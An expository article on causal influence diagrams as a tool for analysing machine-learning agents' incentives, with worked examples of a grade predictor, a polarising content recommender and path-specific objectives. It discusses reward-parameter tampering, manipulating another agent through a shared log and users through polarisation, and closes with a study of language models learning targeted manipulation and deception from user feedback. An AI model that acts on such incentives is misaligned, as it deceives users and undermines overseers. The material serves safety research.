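# Causal influence diagrams: agent incentives and the limits of isolation

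## What a causal influence diagram shows

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision and its surroundings. Its nodes stand for variables: what a decision-maker can observe, what it chooses, what the choice affects, and the quantity it tries to maximise. Its arrows stand for causal influence. Decision analysts invented the original influence diagram in the 1970s to help people make better choices. Since 2019, AI safety researchers, many of them at Google's laboratory DeepMind, have used the causal version to model a machine learning system's situation and work out what the system could gain by knowing or influencing a given variable.

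A causal influence diagram can be enough to rule out an incentive, even without any numbers. If no chain of arrows leads from a system's decision through a user's opinions to the system's reward, the system gains nothing by shifting those opinions, however capable it is. But this conclusion may be wrong if the diagram omits a causal link, such as one created by a file that outlasts the session, a second agent on the same network or a round of retraining.

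### A one-step decision process

The smallest useful example has four nodes and describes a controller that heats a room. The controller reads the current temperature (the state, S₁) and switches the heating on or off (the action, A₁). An hour later the room has a new temperature (the next state, S₂), which determines a score (the reward, R₂). Four arrows connect the nodes: S₁ → A₁, S₁ → S₂, A₁ → S₂ and S₂ → R₂.

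A₁ is a decision node, which researchers usually draw as a square. R₂ is a utility node, which they usually draw as a diamond or an octagon. The two temperatures are structure nodes, also called chance nodes, which represent features of the environment that the agent does not choose directly. Larger diagrams can have several decision and utility nodes, and an agent with several utility nodes maximises their sum.

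The arrow into the decision, S₁ → A₁, is an information link, which means the controller has the temperature available when it chooses. The choice can depend on the temperature but does not have to. It cannot depend directly on a variable that has no link into the decision, however important that variable is. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the system cannot measure activity and has only the step count from a fitness tracker. In the graph, activity has arrows to both step count and fitness, but the recommendation can depend only on the step count.

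A policy is the agent's rule for making a decision based on what it observes. To compare policies numerically, suppose the room starts cold half the time and warm the other half. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room too hot, except that one time in ten the valve sticks and heating has no effect. The reward is 1 if the room ends up comfortable and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected reward of each policy.

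| Policy | Room starts cold | Room starts warm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Never heat | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heat only a cold room | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Heat only a warm room | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The optimal policy is to heat the room only when it is cold. Without the link S₁ → A₁, the controller could only always heat, never heat, or choose at random, and its best possible score would drop from 0.95 to 0.5. Decision analysts call this difference the value of information.

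A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as A₁ → S₂ → R₂. No directed path in the graph may return to its starting point. Representing feedback over time therefore requires a separate copy of each variable for each time step (S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on). The rule also means that the controller cannot observe S₂ before choosing A₁, because A₁ helps determine S₂.

The arrows get their causal meaning from the idea of an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(X = x). If a technician forces the heating off, do(A₁ = off), the policy does not determine A₁ in that run. The change passes forward to S₂ and R₂ but leaves S₁ as it was, because an intervention can alter other variables only along directed paths from the one it sets.

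Setting a variable is different from observing it, and confusing the two can lead someone to choose the worse option. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. For one value of the example's free parameter, treatment 0 would work for the youngest 40 per cent of all patients and treatment 1 only for the youngest 20 per cent. The clinic's records then show that 25 per cent of patients recovered under treatment 1 and that nobody recovered under treatment 0, which only old patients received. Yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure twice as many people as giving everyone treatment 1. The arrows of a causal influence diagram concern what happens when somebody sets the treatment, and the records alone are not enough to work that out.

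### The model behind the graph

The graph gives the structure of an interaction but does not give the numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds them using a structural causal influence model, written ⟨G, E, F, P⟩. G is the graph. E is a set of exogenous variables, one for each node, which stand for whatever the diagram does not explain. The sticking valve, for example, is the exogenous variable of S₂. F is a set of functions, one for every node except the decision, and each function computes its node's value from the node's parents and exogenous variable. P is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another, and it is the source of all the chance in the model.

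The decision node has no function because the decision is still to be made. A policy supplies one, mapping the agent's observations (and an exogenous variable, in case the agent randomises) to a choice. Every node then has a function, so the model is an ordinary structural causal model of Pearl's kind, and the usual definition of an intervention applies. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

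The functions are needed to answer counterfactual questions, which concern what would have happened in one particular run if something had been different. Suppose the controller heats a warm room and the room still ends up comfortable. The valve must have stuck. If that same room had started cold, with the heating on, it would have stayed cold. A table of probabilities gives only the general result that a heated cold room ends up comfortable nine times in ten. With the functions, we can infer that the valve stuck in the actual run and keep it stuck in the imagined one.

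Since the graph doesn't specify the functions relating its variables, an arrow means only that an effect is possible, while a missing arrow rules out a direct effect. *Agent Incentives* therefore says that a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model compatible with the graph has it. Besides the value of information, the paper gives graphical tests for two other incentives. There is a response incentive on a variable if some intervention on it would change the decision under every optimal policy, and an instrumental control incentive if the decision affects utility through that variable.

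This analysis assumes an optimal policy, and a real system may fall well short of one. A trained network also may not have a utility in any serious sense. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, concede that the utility is "a kind of fiction". Developers often freeze a system's parameters before release, and after that no reward signal reaches it. The system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training, and in their view the diagram applies as long as that description predicts its behaviour well. They acknowledge that the description is less helpful for systems of limited rationality and for inputs designed to make an imperfect system fail.

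### From advising people to predicting systems

Influence diagrams began as an alternative to decision trees, which could grow too large. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report, which was hard to find until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). Influence diagrams also appealed from the start because they made communication easier. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, begin by complaining that mathematical descriptions are a poor way to communicate with most people, who have no training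 in them.

In these early diagrams, an arrow between two uncertain quantities meant only that one was relevant to beliefs about the other. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 paper posted online much later, note that decision analysts had avoided talking about causes, largely because they lacked a precise definition. They offered one based on decisions. An influence diagram is causal if every variable in it stays the same whatever the decision-maker does, as long as the values of that variable's parents are held fixed.

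Pearl meanwhile developed the general theory of causal graphs. Its three levels cover predictions from observed correlations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, and each level requires stronger assumptions than the one below. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reviews these levels before extending them to several agents. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid joined the two traditions in what he called a functional influence diagram, an earlier name for the structural causal influence model. However, Dawid (2014) argues for an approach to causal inference that does not use the model's functions, and finds it simpler both philosophically and mathematically.

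Decision analysts draw a diagram to find the best choice and recommend it. In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues began using the diagrams for a different purpose. They assumed that training would push a system towards the best choice, and used the diagram to find out what that choice would involve. The older use continues. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent builds a causal influence diagram of its task, then consults it before acting and revises it as it goes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams for theory instead, to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

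*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the whole line of incentive analysis as descriptive because it identifies what an agent has an incentive to do, given a causal graph. The theorems take the graph as an assumption, so whether it matches the world has to be established separately.

### What a diagram may leave out

No diagram can include every variable, so the modeller needs rules for leaving some out. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give two requirements. First, there should be a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention on X could affect Y. Second, if two variables remain correlated after accounting for certain others, the graph must not imply that they are independent given those others.

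Within those limits, one can often marginalise out a variable (sum it away). In the heating example, one can drop S₂ and draw arrows from S₁ and A₁ straight to R₂. The function for R₂ then incorporates the function for S₂, and the expected rewards in the table and the optimal policy stay the same. However, one can no longer use the diagram to determine whether the controller has a reason to influence S₂.

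A variable cannot be left out of the diagram if it is a common cause of two remaining nodes. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues show this with reward modelling, a training method in which an agent learns what to maximise from human feedback. People judge the agent's past behaviour by their own preferences, which the agent does not observe. Developers train a reward model on the feedback collected so far, and the reward model computes the next reward. The reward model can be left out of the diagram, with arrows running directly from the feedback to the rewards, but the preferences have to stay because they influence every piece of feedback.

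If one deletes them anyway, the graph implies that, once the agent's behaviour is known, one judgement carries no information about the next. This is false, because a person who marked down a rude answer yesterday will probably mark down a rude answer today. Drawing an arrow from the first judgement to the second would restore the correlation, but it would also falsely imply that altering the first judgement would change the second.

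Heckerman and Shachter give a medical example of the same error, in which a genotype influences both lung cancer and cardiovascular status. If the diagram omits the genotype, it needs extra arrows to account for the correlation, and these create a path from smoking to cardiovascular status even though smoking has no effect on it in the example. They also illustrate the opposite error with a person betting on a fair coin. If the diagram omits the coin, the chance of winning is one half whichever way the person bets, so a purely probabilistic diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win. A causal diagram does need that arrow, because on any given toss changing the bet would change whether the person wins, but a modeller who looks only at frequencies will miss it.

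*Agent Incentives* requires exogenous variables to be independent, so any influence shared by two nodes must appear as its own node. Bareinboim and colleagues allow one unobserved factor to affect several variables. They add that agents differ in which variables they treat as exogenous. For example, a patient's DNA is exogenous for a physician who cannot see it and an ordinary variable for one who can.

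*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for building influence diagrams in which a variable that contributes no value of its own gets no value node. The variable can still be in the graph, because it may matter instrumentally, through what it causes.

The modeller also chooses how finely to divide things up, and this choice can hide a safety assumption. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning treats the rule that computes rewards as a constant. In practice, a physical system computes the reward, and that system is part of the world the agent acts on. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues split the state into two nodes, one for the ordinary environment and one for the reward function's current parameters. In this finer diagram, a path runs from the action through the parameters to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with the parameters. The coarse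 diagram allows the same possibility, but few readers would look for it inside a single node labelled "state".

### Isolation and information channels

Incentive analysis takes the graph as given. Two more terms are useful for asking what keeps the graph accurate. Their definitions are working ones for the cases that follow, not necessarily standard ones.

The wider system is everything that has a causal connection to an interaction but does not appear in its diagram. An interaction is isolated if it meets two conditions. Inward isolation means that no outside decision affects the agent's observations or utility. Outward isolation means that no path runs from the agent's decision through the wider system and back to its utility. The sticking valve violates neither condition, because it is a random fault that does not depend on anyone's decision. A neighbour who turns up their heating and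 warms the shared wall breaks inward isolation.

If an occupant opens a window whenever the room gets too hot, soon enough for it to end the hour comfortable, the action affects the reward through a person. Outward isolation therefore fails, and so does inward isolation, because the occupant's decision affects the reward. "Always heat" now scores 1 in a warm room instead of 0.1, and its overall score rises to 0.95, matching the previous best policy. The temperature reading, which was worth 0.45 to the controller, is now worth nothing, because the controller can leave the heating on and rely on the occupant. The four-arrow graph is still formally correct, because one can sum out the occupant and include their effect in the arrow A₁ → S₂, but it no longer shows that the controller's score depends on the occupant opening a window.

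An information channel is a directed path, ending in an information link, by which one decision can change the information available to a later decision or to another agent's decision. Suppose a day controller and a night controller share a log. The day controller's decision D₁ affects its own reward U₁ and the contents of the log, L. The night controller reads the log before making its decision D₂, which affects its own reward U₂. The arrows are D₁ → U₁, D₁ → L, L → D₂ and D₂ → U₂.

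The path D₁ → L → D₂ is a channel, but it gives the day controller no incentive to write one thing in the log rather than another, because no path leads from D₂ to U₁. If the building's owner starts to score the day controller on the energy bill for the full 24 hours, the graph gains an arrow D₂ → U₁, which completes the path D₁ → L → D₂ → U₁. A log entry that leads the night controller to heat less can then raise the day controller's score, whether or not the entry is accurate. Even then, the graph shows only that the incentive is possible. To find out whether it exists, one has to fix the night controller's policy, which turns D₂ into an ordinary node with a function. If that policy ignores the log, the day controller gains nothing by changing what it writes there.

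The same distinction applies when a single agent makes both decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) uses a classic economics problem in which a consumer decides how much to spend now, c₁, and how much of the savings to spend later, c₂. The consumer maximises u(c₁) + βu(c₂), where β is a number below 1 that discounts the future. With 10 units of money, no later income, logarithmic utility and β = 2/3, the best plan is to spend 6 and save 4. If the first decision is chosen to maximise u(c₁) alone, the consumer spends all 10. Savings still determine how much the consumer can spend later, but without u(c₂) in the objective, no path leads from the second decision to anything the first is meant to maximise, so the consumer has no reason to save.

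## A grade predictor: what information an agent uses

Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* analyses an invented case in which a university wants a model that predicts applicants' grades, so that it can decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The paper's graph shows that race can affect the predictions even if the model never receives it as an input.

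The model's inputs are the applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. The predicted grade is the decision node, with information links from gender and high school. The utility node, accuracy, has arrows from the predicted grade and the actual grade. Gender affects nothing except as an input to the prediction.

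The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Half of the applicants belong to racial group A and half to racial group B. Seventy per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B attended the better of two high schools, so half of all applicants went there. Grades are high or low. Students from the better school earn a high grade with probability 0.8, and students from the other school do so with probability 0.2. Accuracy is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

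### Which observations matter

To find out which inputs are useful, one traces the paths along which information can flow. Influence runs only along the arrows, but information can also run against them, since wet ground is evidence of rain. A path here may therefore follow arrows in either direction. Whether it carries information depends on what one already knows, and the test for this is d-separation. It has a rule for each way a path can pass through a node:

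- In a chain, such as race → high school → education, information flows until one learns the middle variable. Once the school is known, race tells us nothing more about education.
- In a fork, such as step count ← activity → fitness in the calorie example, the middle variable causes both of its neighbours. Again, information flows until one learns the middle variable.
- In a collider, such as predicted grade → accuracy ← grade, two arrows meet. No information flows until one learns the middle variable or something it affects. Someone who learns that a prediction was correct can then work out the grade from the prediction.

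A single blocked node blocks the whole path. A set of known variables d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them. The two nodes are then independent, given that set, in every model compatible with the graph. If any path stays open, they are dependent, given that set, in at least one such model.

An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect. In symbols,

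X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where Pa^D is the set of observations, D is the decision and U^D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D.

To test whether gender is requisite, we treat the predicted grade and high school as known. The predicted grade blocks the chain gender → predicted grade → accuracy. The other path is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it lets information through, but high school blocks the path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. High school is requisite because nothing blocks the path high school → education → grade → accuracy.

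Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph. For the grade predictor, this removes only the link from gender. In the calorie example, an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count would lose its link, because it could add no information beyond the step count.

### Information without influence, and influence without information

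To check whether a graph admits value of information for a variable X, one adds the link X → D and tests whether X is requisite in the new graph. The test applies only to variables that the decision D does not affect, because the new link would otherwise create a cycle.

Knowing the school raises the model's best accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, so the school is worth 0.3. Race then adds nothing, because either the school or the predicted grade blocks every path from race to accuracy. The actual grade would add 0.2, but the model cannot observe it. When an unobserved variable has value, a system may try to infer it from what it does observe. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2019 that if the diagram is only approximate, the system may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player peeking at an opponent's cards.

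There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if, for some setting of the exogenous variables, intervening on X would change the decision while the policy stays fixed. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

The path race → high school → predicted grade remains in the minimal reduction, so race can have a response incentive, and with the numbers above it does. The only optimal policy predicts a high grade for everyone from the better school and a low grade for everyone else. Changing an applicant's race therefore changes the prediction whenever it would change their school. This applies to at least 40 per cent of applicants, the gap between the groups' attendance rates, and the exact share depends on the functions behind the probabilities. The policy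 also exaggerates the difference between the groups. It predicts high grades for 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, whereas 62 and 38 per cent actually earn them.

If the university removes the school from the inputs, the results for race reverse. No directed path now leads from race to the prediction, so there is no response incentive, but race has become valuable. A group A student earns a high grade with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a group B student earns a low grade with the same probability, so a model given race as an input could reach an accuracy of 0.62 instead of 0.5.

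The direction of the arrows matters for response incentives. Reversing the arrow race → high school would produce a diagram that fits the same statistics and leads to the same conclusions about the value of information. But the new diagram would have no directed path from race to the prediction, so it would wrongly rule out the response incentive.

The example also assumes that some arrows are absent. If race affected grades other than through the school, it could be worth knowing even when the model sees the school. Less obviously, race could also be worth knowing if family wealth affects both school and grade. As an extreme case, suppose students attend the better school if they belong to group A or have a wealthy family, and earn a high grade only if their family is wealthy. Wealth is independent of race, and 40 per cent of families in each group are wealthy. High school is now a collider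 between race and wealth, so knowing the school makes race informative. A group B student at the better school must be wealthy, while a group A student there probably is not. Adding race to the inputs raises the best accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, even though race has no effect on grades.

### Why the criteria hold

A graphical criterion for an incentive is sound if, whenever a graph fails it, no model compatible with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever a graph satisfies it, at least one compatible model has the incentive. No test based on the graph alone could then correctly rule out the incentive in more graphs. Everitt and colleagues show that the two criteria above are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Diagrams with several decisions need further conditions.

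The soundness proof starts with an optimal policy that uses nonrequisite observations and replaces each of those observations with a fixed value. The grade predictor, for example, could treat every applicant as a woman. The expected score stays the same because the replaced observations are independent of any utility the decision can affect, given the remaining observations and the decision. Some optimal policy therefore uses only requisite observations, and observing a nonrequisite variable has no value for the agent. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, intervening on X cannot change anything this policy uses. The policy is optimal and does not respond to X, so there is no response incentive on X.

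Proving completeness requires building a model in which the incentive exists. In one such model of the grade graph, race normally equals 1, and the school equals race multiplied by a fair coin that lands on 1 or −1. Education copies the school, and the grade copies education. The prediction can be −1, 0 or 1, and accuracy is the prediction multiplied by the grade. The agent scores 1 every time only if it always predicts the school's value. If race is set to 0, the school becomes 0 however the coin lands, so the prediction can no longer follow the coin and must change for at least one outcome. Every optimal policy therefore responds to race.

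The general proof also covers open paths that contain colliders. On these paths, each observation shows only whether two hidden coins landed the same way, and the agent must multiply the observations to find the value that earns the reward. The result for the value of information follows, because if every optimal policy depends on an observation, removing its link must lower the best possible score.

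An open path alone would not prove this, because information can be relevant without improving any decision. In the wealth example, if half of all families were wealthy, race would still be evidence about grades, but the best accuracy would be 0.75 with or without it. Nielsen and Jensen attempted the proof earlier, in 1999, but showed only that the utility depends on the observation. Read literally, their criterion also treats the observation being tested as already known, so the high school would block its own path and appear useless.

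### When an incentive is unfair

Counterfactual fairness, a definition from Kusner and colleagues in 2017, requires that a decision would have been the same had a sensitive attribute been different. Formally, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

Pr(D_a′ = d | pa^D, a) = Pr(D = d | pa^D, a)

for every decision d, every possible set of observations pa^D, and every pair of values a and a′. The term D_a′ is the decision the same person would have received if A had been a′.

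The optimal policy always predicts a high grade for group A applicants from the better school. Had they belonged to group B, at least four in seven of them would have attended the other school and received a low prediction. Their probability of a high prediction is therefore 1 in group A but would be at most 3/7 in group B, so the policy is unfair by this definition.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If an optimal policy is fair, we can make it deterministic by always choosing whichever of its possible decisions comes first on a fixed list. The resulting policy is still optimal and does not respond to the attribute. Conversely, an optimal policy that never responds to the attribute is fair.

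The theorem does not guarantee that a trained model will be fair when there is no response incentive. If gender is the only input, every policy has an accuracy of 0.5, including one that predicts high grades for women and low grades for men. That policy is optimal and unfair, although a fair policy would score equally well.

People disagree about whether a response incentive on race is always a problem. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, describe a model that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded, though not how many happen, so the model has a response incentive on race. They note the objection that address is reasonable for an insurer to use, and suggest counting an incentive as unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive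 and value of information. By this criterion, neither the accident model nor the grade predictor that sees the school would have an unfair incentive on race. The criterion looks too lenient for the accident model, which would penalise people for how often accidents in their area are recorded.

The value of information can still distinguish cases with the same response incentives. The 2019 paper uses the example of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate because women applied to more competitive departments. A university might use an applicant's choice of department only to fill the right number of places, or it might use it covertly to alter the balance of men and women. Both cases have the path gender → department → admission, but only the covert policy gives the university a reason to infer gender.

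### Removing an input while a proxy remains

The remedy in *Agent Incentives* is to take away the model's access to the high school, which removes the only directed path from race to the prediction. In the numerical example, accuracy then falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Knowing race would also now raise the model's score by 0.12, so any input that reveals race can improve that score.

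Suppose the university keeps the applicant's postcode as an input, and race affects postcode. One postcode is home to 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, and everyone else lives in the other. Postcode has no further connection to school or grades. The model can reach an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.596 by predicting high grades for the mostly group A postcode. Every optimal policy again responds to race, now through an input that is useful only because it reveals race.

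| Inputs besides gender | Best accuracy | Gain from adding race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| None | 0.5 | 0.12 | No |
| Postcode | 0.596 | 0.024 | Yes |

Inward isolation fails here, though a list of inputs would not show it. If admissions staff at the better high school begin to favour group A, that changes which school applicants attended, which in turn changes the university's predictions. Removing race from the inputs does not cut this path. Deleting race from the original diagram would not make it wrong, since race affects only the high school, but the diagram would no longer show the response incentive. Once the diagram includes both school and postcode, race has to stay because it is a common cause of the two.

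To find such paths, the modeller has to ask what causes each remaining input, because the graph includes only the causes someone has drawn. Even with a complete graph, it is hard to say exactly when a system is using one variable as a proxy for another. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list this as an open problem, and add that graphical analysis can show whether a response incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

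## A content recommender: what an agent gains by influencing

Unlike the grade predictor, which cannot change the grades it predicts, a content recommender can change its users. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an algorithm chooses which posts to show a social media user, and its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, without polarising users to make their clicks more predictable.

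The decision node is the choice of posts. The recommender observes a model of the user's opinions, which depends on the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions affect the influenced opinions, which the user holds after seeing the posts. Clicks are the utility node, with arrows from the posts and the influenced opinions.

The following numbers are illustrative. The recommender chooses between an apolitical post and a political one. Users click the apolitical post with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions. Everyone starts out unpolarised, and the political post polarises anyone who sees it. Polarised users click it with probability 0.7, while unpolarised users would click it with probability 0.4. The optimal policy is therefore to show the political post, which scores 0.7 compared with 0.5 for the apolitical post.

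### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could raise its best expected utility by deciding how that variable gets its value. Formally, X has value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g^X} E_π[U_{g^X}],

where g^X is a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. A graph admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

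Both the original and the influenced opinions meet this criterion. The recommender's model of the user also meets it, because a more accurate model would lead to better choices. The model's only path to clicks runs through the recommender's own decision, and the minimal reduction matters for paths of this kind. Everitt and colleagues describe a man who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and checking whether his newspaper has arrived. He would gain from a more accurate forecast but not from controlling the newspaper, because its arrival is a nonrequisite observation.

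Suppose one user in ten has such firm views that no post polarises them, and the recommender can tell who they are. It shows them the apolitical post and scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 overall. If it could choose users' original opinions, it would make everyone persuadable and score 0.7. Control over those opinions is therefore worth 0.02, but the recommender cannot exercise it because users form them before it chooses anything.

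The 2019 work on incentives called this an intervention incentive. Carey and colleagues object that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could cause this. Value of control can also miss influence that the agent already has. If the political post polarises everyone, direct control over the influenced opinions would not raise the score above 0.7, so they have no value of control.

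### The instrumental control incentive

To find out whether the agent benefits from the influence it already has, we need a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}. This is the utility if the agent's actual decision stands but X takes the value it would have had under another decision, d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given observations pa^D, if some d satisfies

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]

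for every optimal policy π*.

This is like giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts through everything else. The table shows the probability of a click when the two copies can differ.

| Post the user sees | Opinions as after the apolitical post | Opinions as after the political post |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Political | 0.4 | 0.7 |

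The optimal policy scores 0.7. If the user sees the political post but keeps the opinions they would have had after the apolitical one, the score drops to 0.4. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. It has none on the original opinions, because its choice of post doesn't change them and so the score stays at 0.7.

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d always equals X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the utility. The completeness proof uses a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it. The agent scores 1 by choosing 1, but would score 0 if X instead took the value it has when the agent chooses 0.

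This incentive is close to an intention, but the two can differ. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) compares two tests of intent. Under the established test, an agent intends an outcome if it would choose differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. The recommender does not intend to polarise anyone by this test, because the political post still wins by 0.7 to 0.5 among users who are already polarised. Under Carey's own test, an agent intends to influence a variable if its chosen action would lose its advantage without its effect on that variable. The recommender does intend to polarise by this test, because the political post would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, below the apolitical post's 0.5. Both tests have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so the graph cannot settle the disagreement.

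### Rewarding predicted clicks

The designers can keep the user's opinions from affecting the reward, even though they cannot easily stop posts from affecting those opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The political post then scores 0.4 and the apolitical post 0.5. No arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so the recommender no longer has an instrumental control incentive on them. It still has such an incentive on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to show posts the user would like.

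This works only if the click model has learned how the original user would respond to each post, without learning how the posts change people. If developers train it on ordinary click records, it will predict 0.7 for the political post, because everyone who saw that post became polarised. The recommender will then choose the political post again, even though the diagram has no path from opinions to reward.

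To remove the effect of earlier posts on later clicks, Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent, or collecting data by showing each user only one post. In the numerical example, however, the political post polarises users before they decide whether to click, so even a user who sees a single post clicks it with probability 0.7. The designers need the probability that a user would click the post without being polarised by it, which is 0.4. They can't get this from the records, because everyone who sees the post is polarised. Carey points out that experiments cannot reveal such hypothetical clicks without further assumptions. He cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues that infers users' opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour over long interactions.

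A diagram can also hide an incentive when its utility node is a learned estimate of reward. In an example Carey credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the future state. If the utility node is the estimate, the agent's effect on the future state looks like a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its influence on the future may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

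The click model must also stay frozen. Suppose the recommender's objective covers two rounds, and between them developers retrain the click model on users' latest behaviour. Showing the apolitical post twice scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Showing the political post first scores only 0.4, but the retrained model then predicts 0.7 for a second political post, giving a total of 1.1. Retraining restores the path from opinions to reward, so outward isolation fails.

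### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this redesign. They call part of the environment delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and suggest political beliefs as an example. A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action on utility except those that pass through the delicate variables. The calculation gives these variables the values they would have had under a default action.

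Designers can estimate those values by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how the variables normally change, or by holding them at their current values, as in the frozen click model. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, because that would restore the incentive.

The result depends on the default. If the default is the apolitical post, the political post scores 0.4, because the calculation assumes that opinions stay unpolarised. If the default is the political post, that post scores 0.7, because the calculation assumes that the user is polarised. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinions in either case, but it polarises everyone when the political post is the default.

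### Side effects

Farquhar and colleagues show how such an agent behaves in a small example. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the agent takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, even through a random move by the agent, the agent takes the short route. The objective removes the reason to push the person in, but gives the agent no reason to avoid accidents or help the person out of the river.

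The recommender can cause harm in the same way. Suppose unpolarised users would click the political post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. Showing that post now earns a predicted-click reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the alternative. The recommender therefore shows it because users already like it, and this polarises them even though their change of opinion adds nothing to the reward.

Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover such cases. There is an impact incentive on X, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy moves X more than a set distance from its value under the baseline. A graph admits one if and only if X and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. Unlike with an instrumental control incentive, X does not have to lie on the path to utility. (The printed definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision,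 which contradicts the theorem and appears to be a slip.)

A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand competing influences, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. In their simulation, users' interests drifted even when the recommendations were random. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. If a recommender has an incentive to make users angry, and anger is correlated with polarisation, removing the incentive to influence opinions may change little.

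Designers can give the recommender a reason to protect users' opinions by including them in its objective. An impact measure subtracts a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline value. In the original example, any penalty above 0.2 for polarising a user makes the apolitical post the better choice. The penalty also creates an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because the recommender gains by keeping them near the baseline. Carey considers this appropriate if, for example, politically motivated creators are driving users towards extremism and the recommender should counteract them. He prefers a path-specific objective when users should be free to develop new interests.

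### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers can also train on a signal that the system can influence, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from such training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. In each round, they collected its conversations with simulated users and trained it to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation, each lasting one or two turns.

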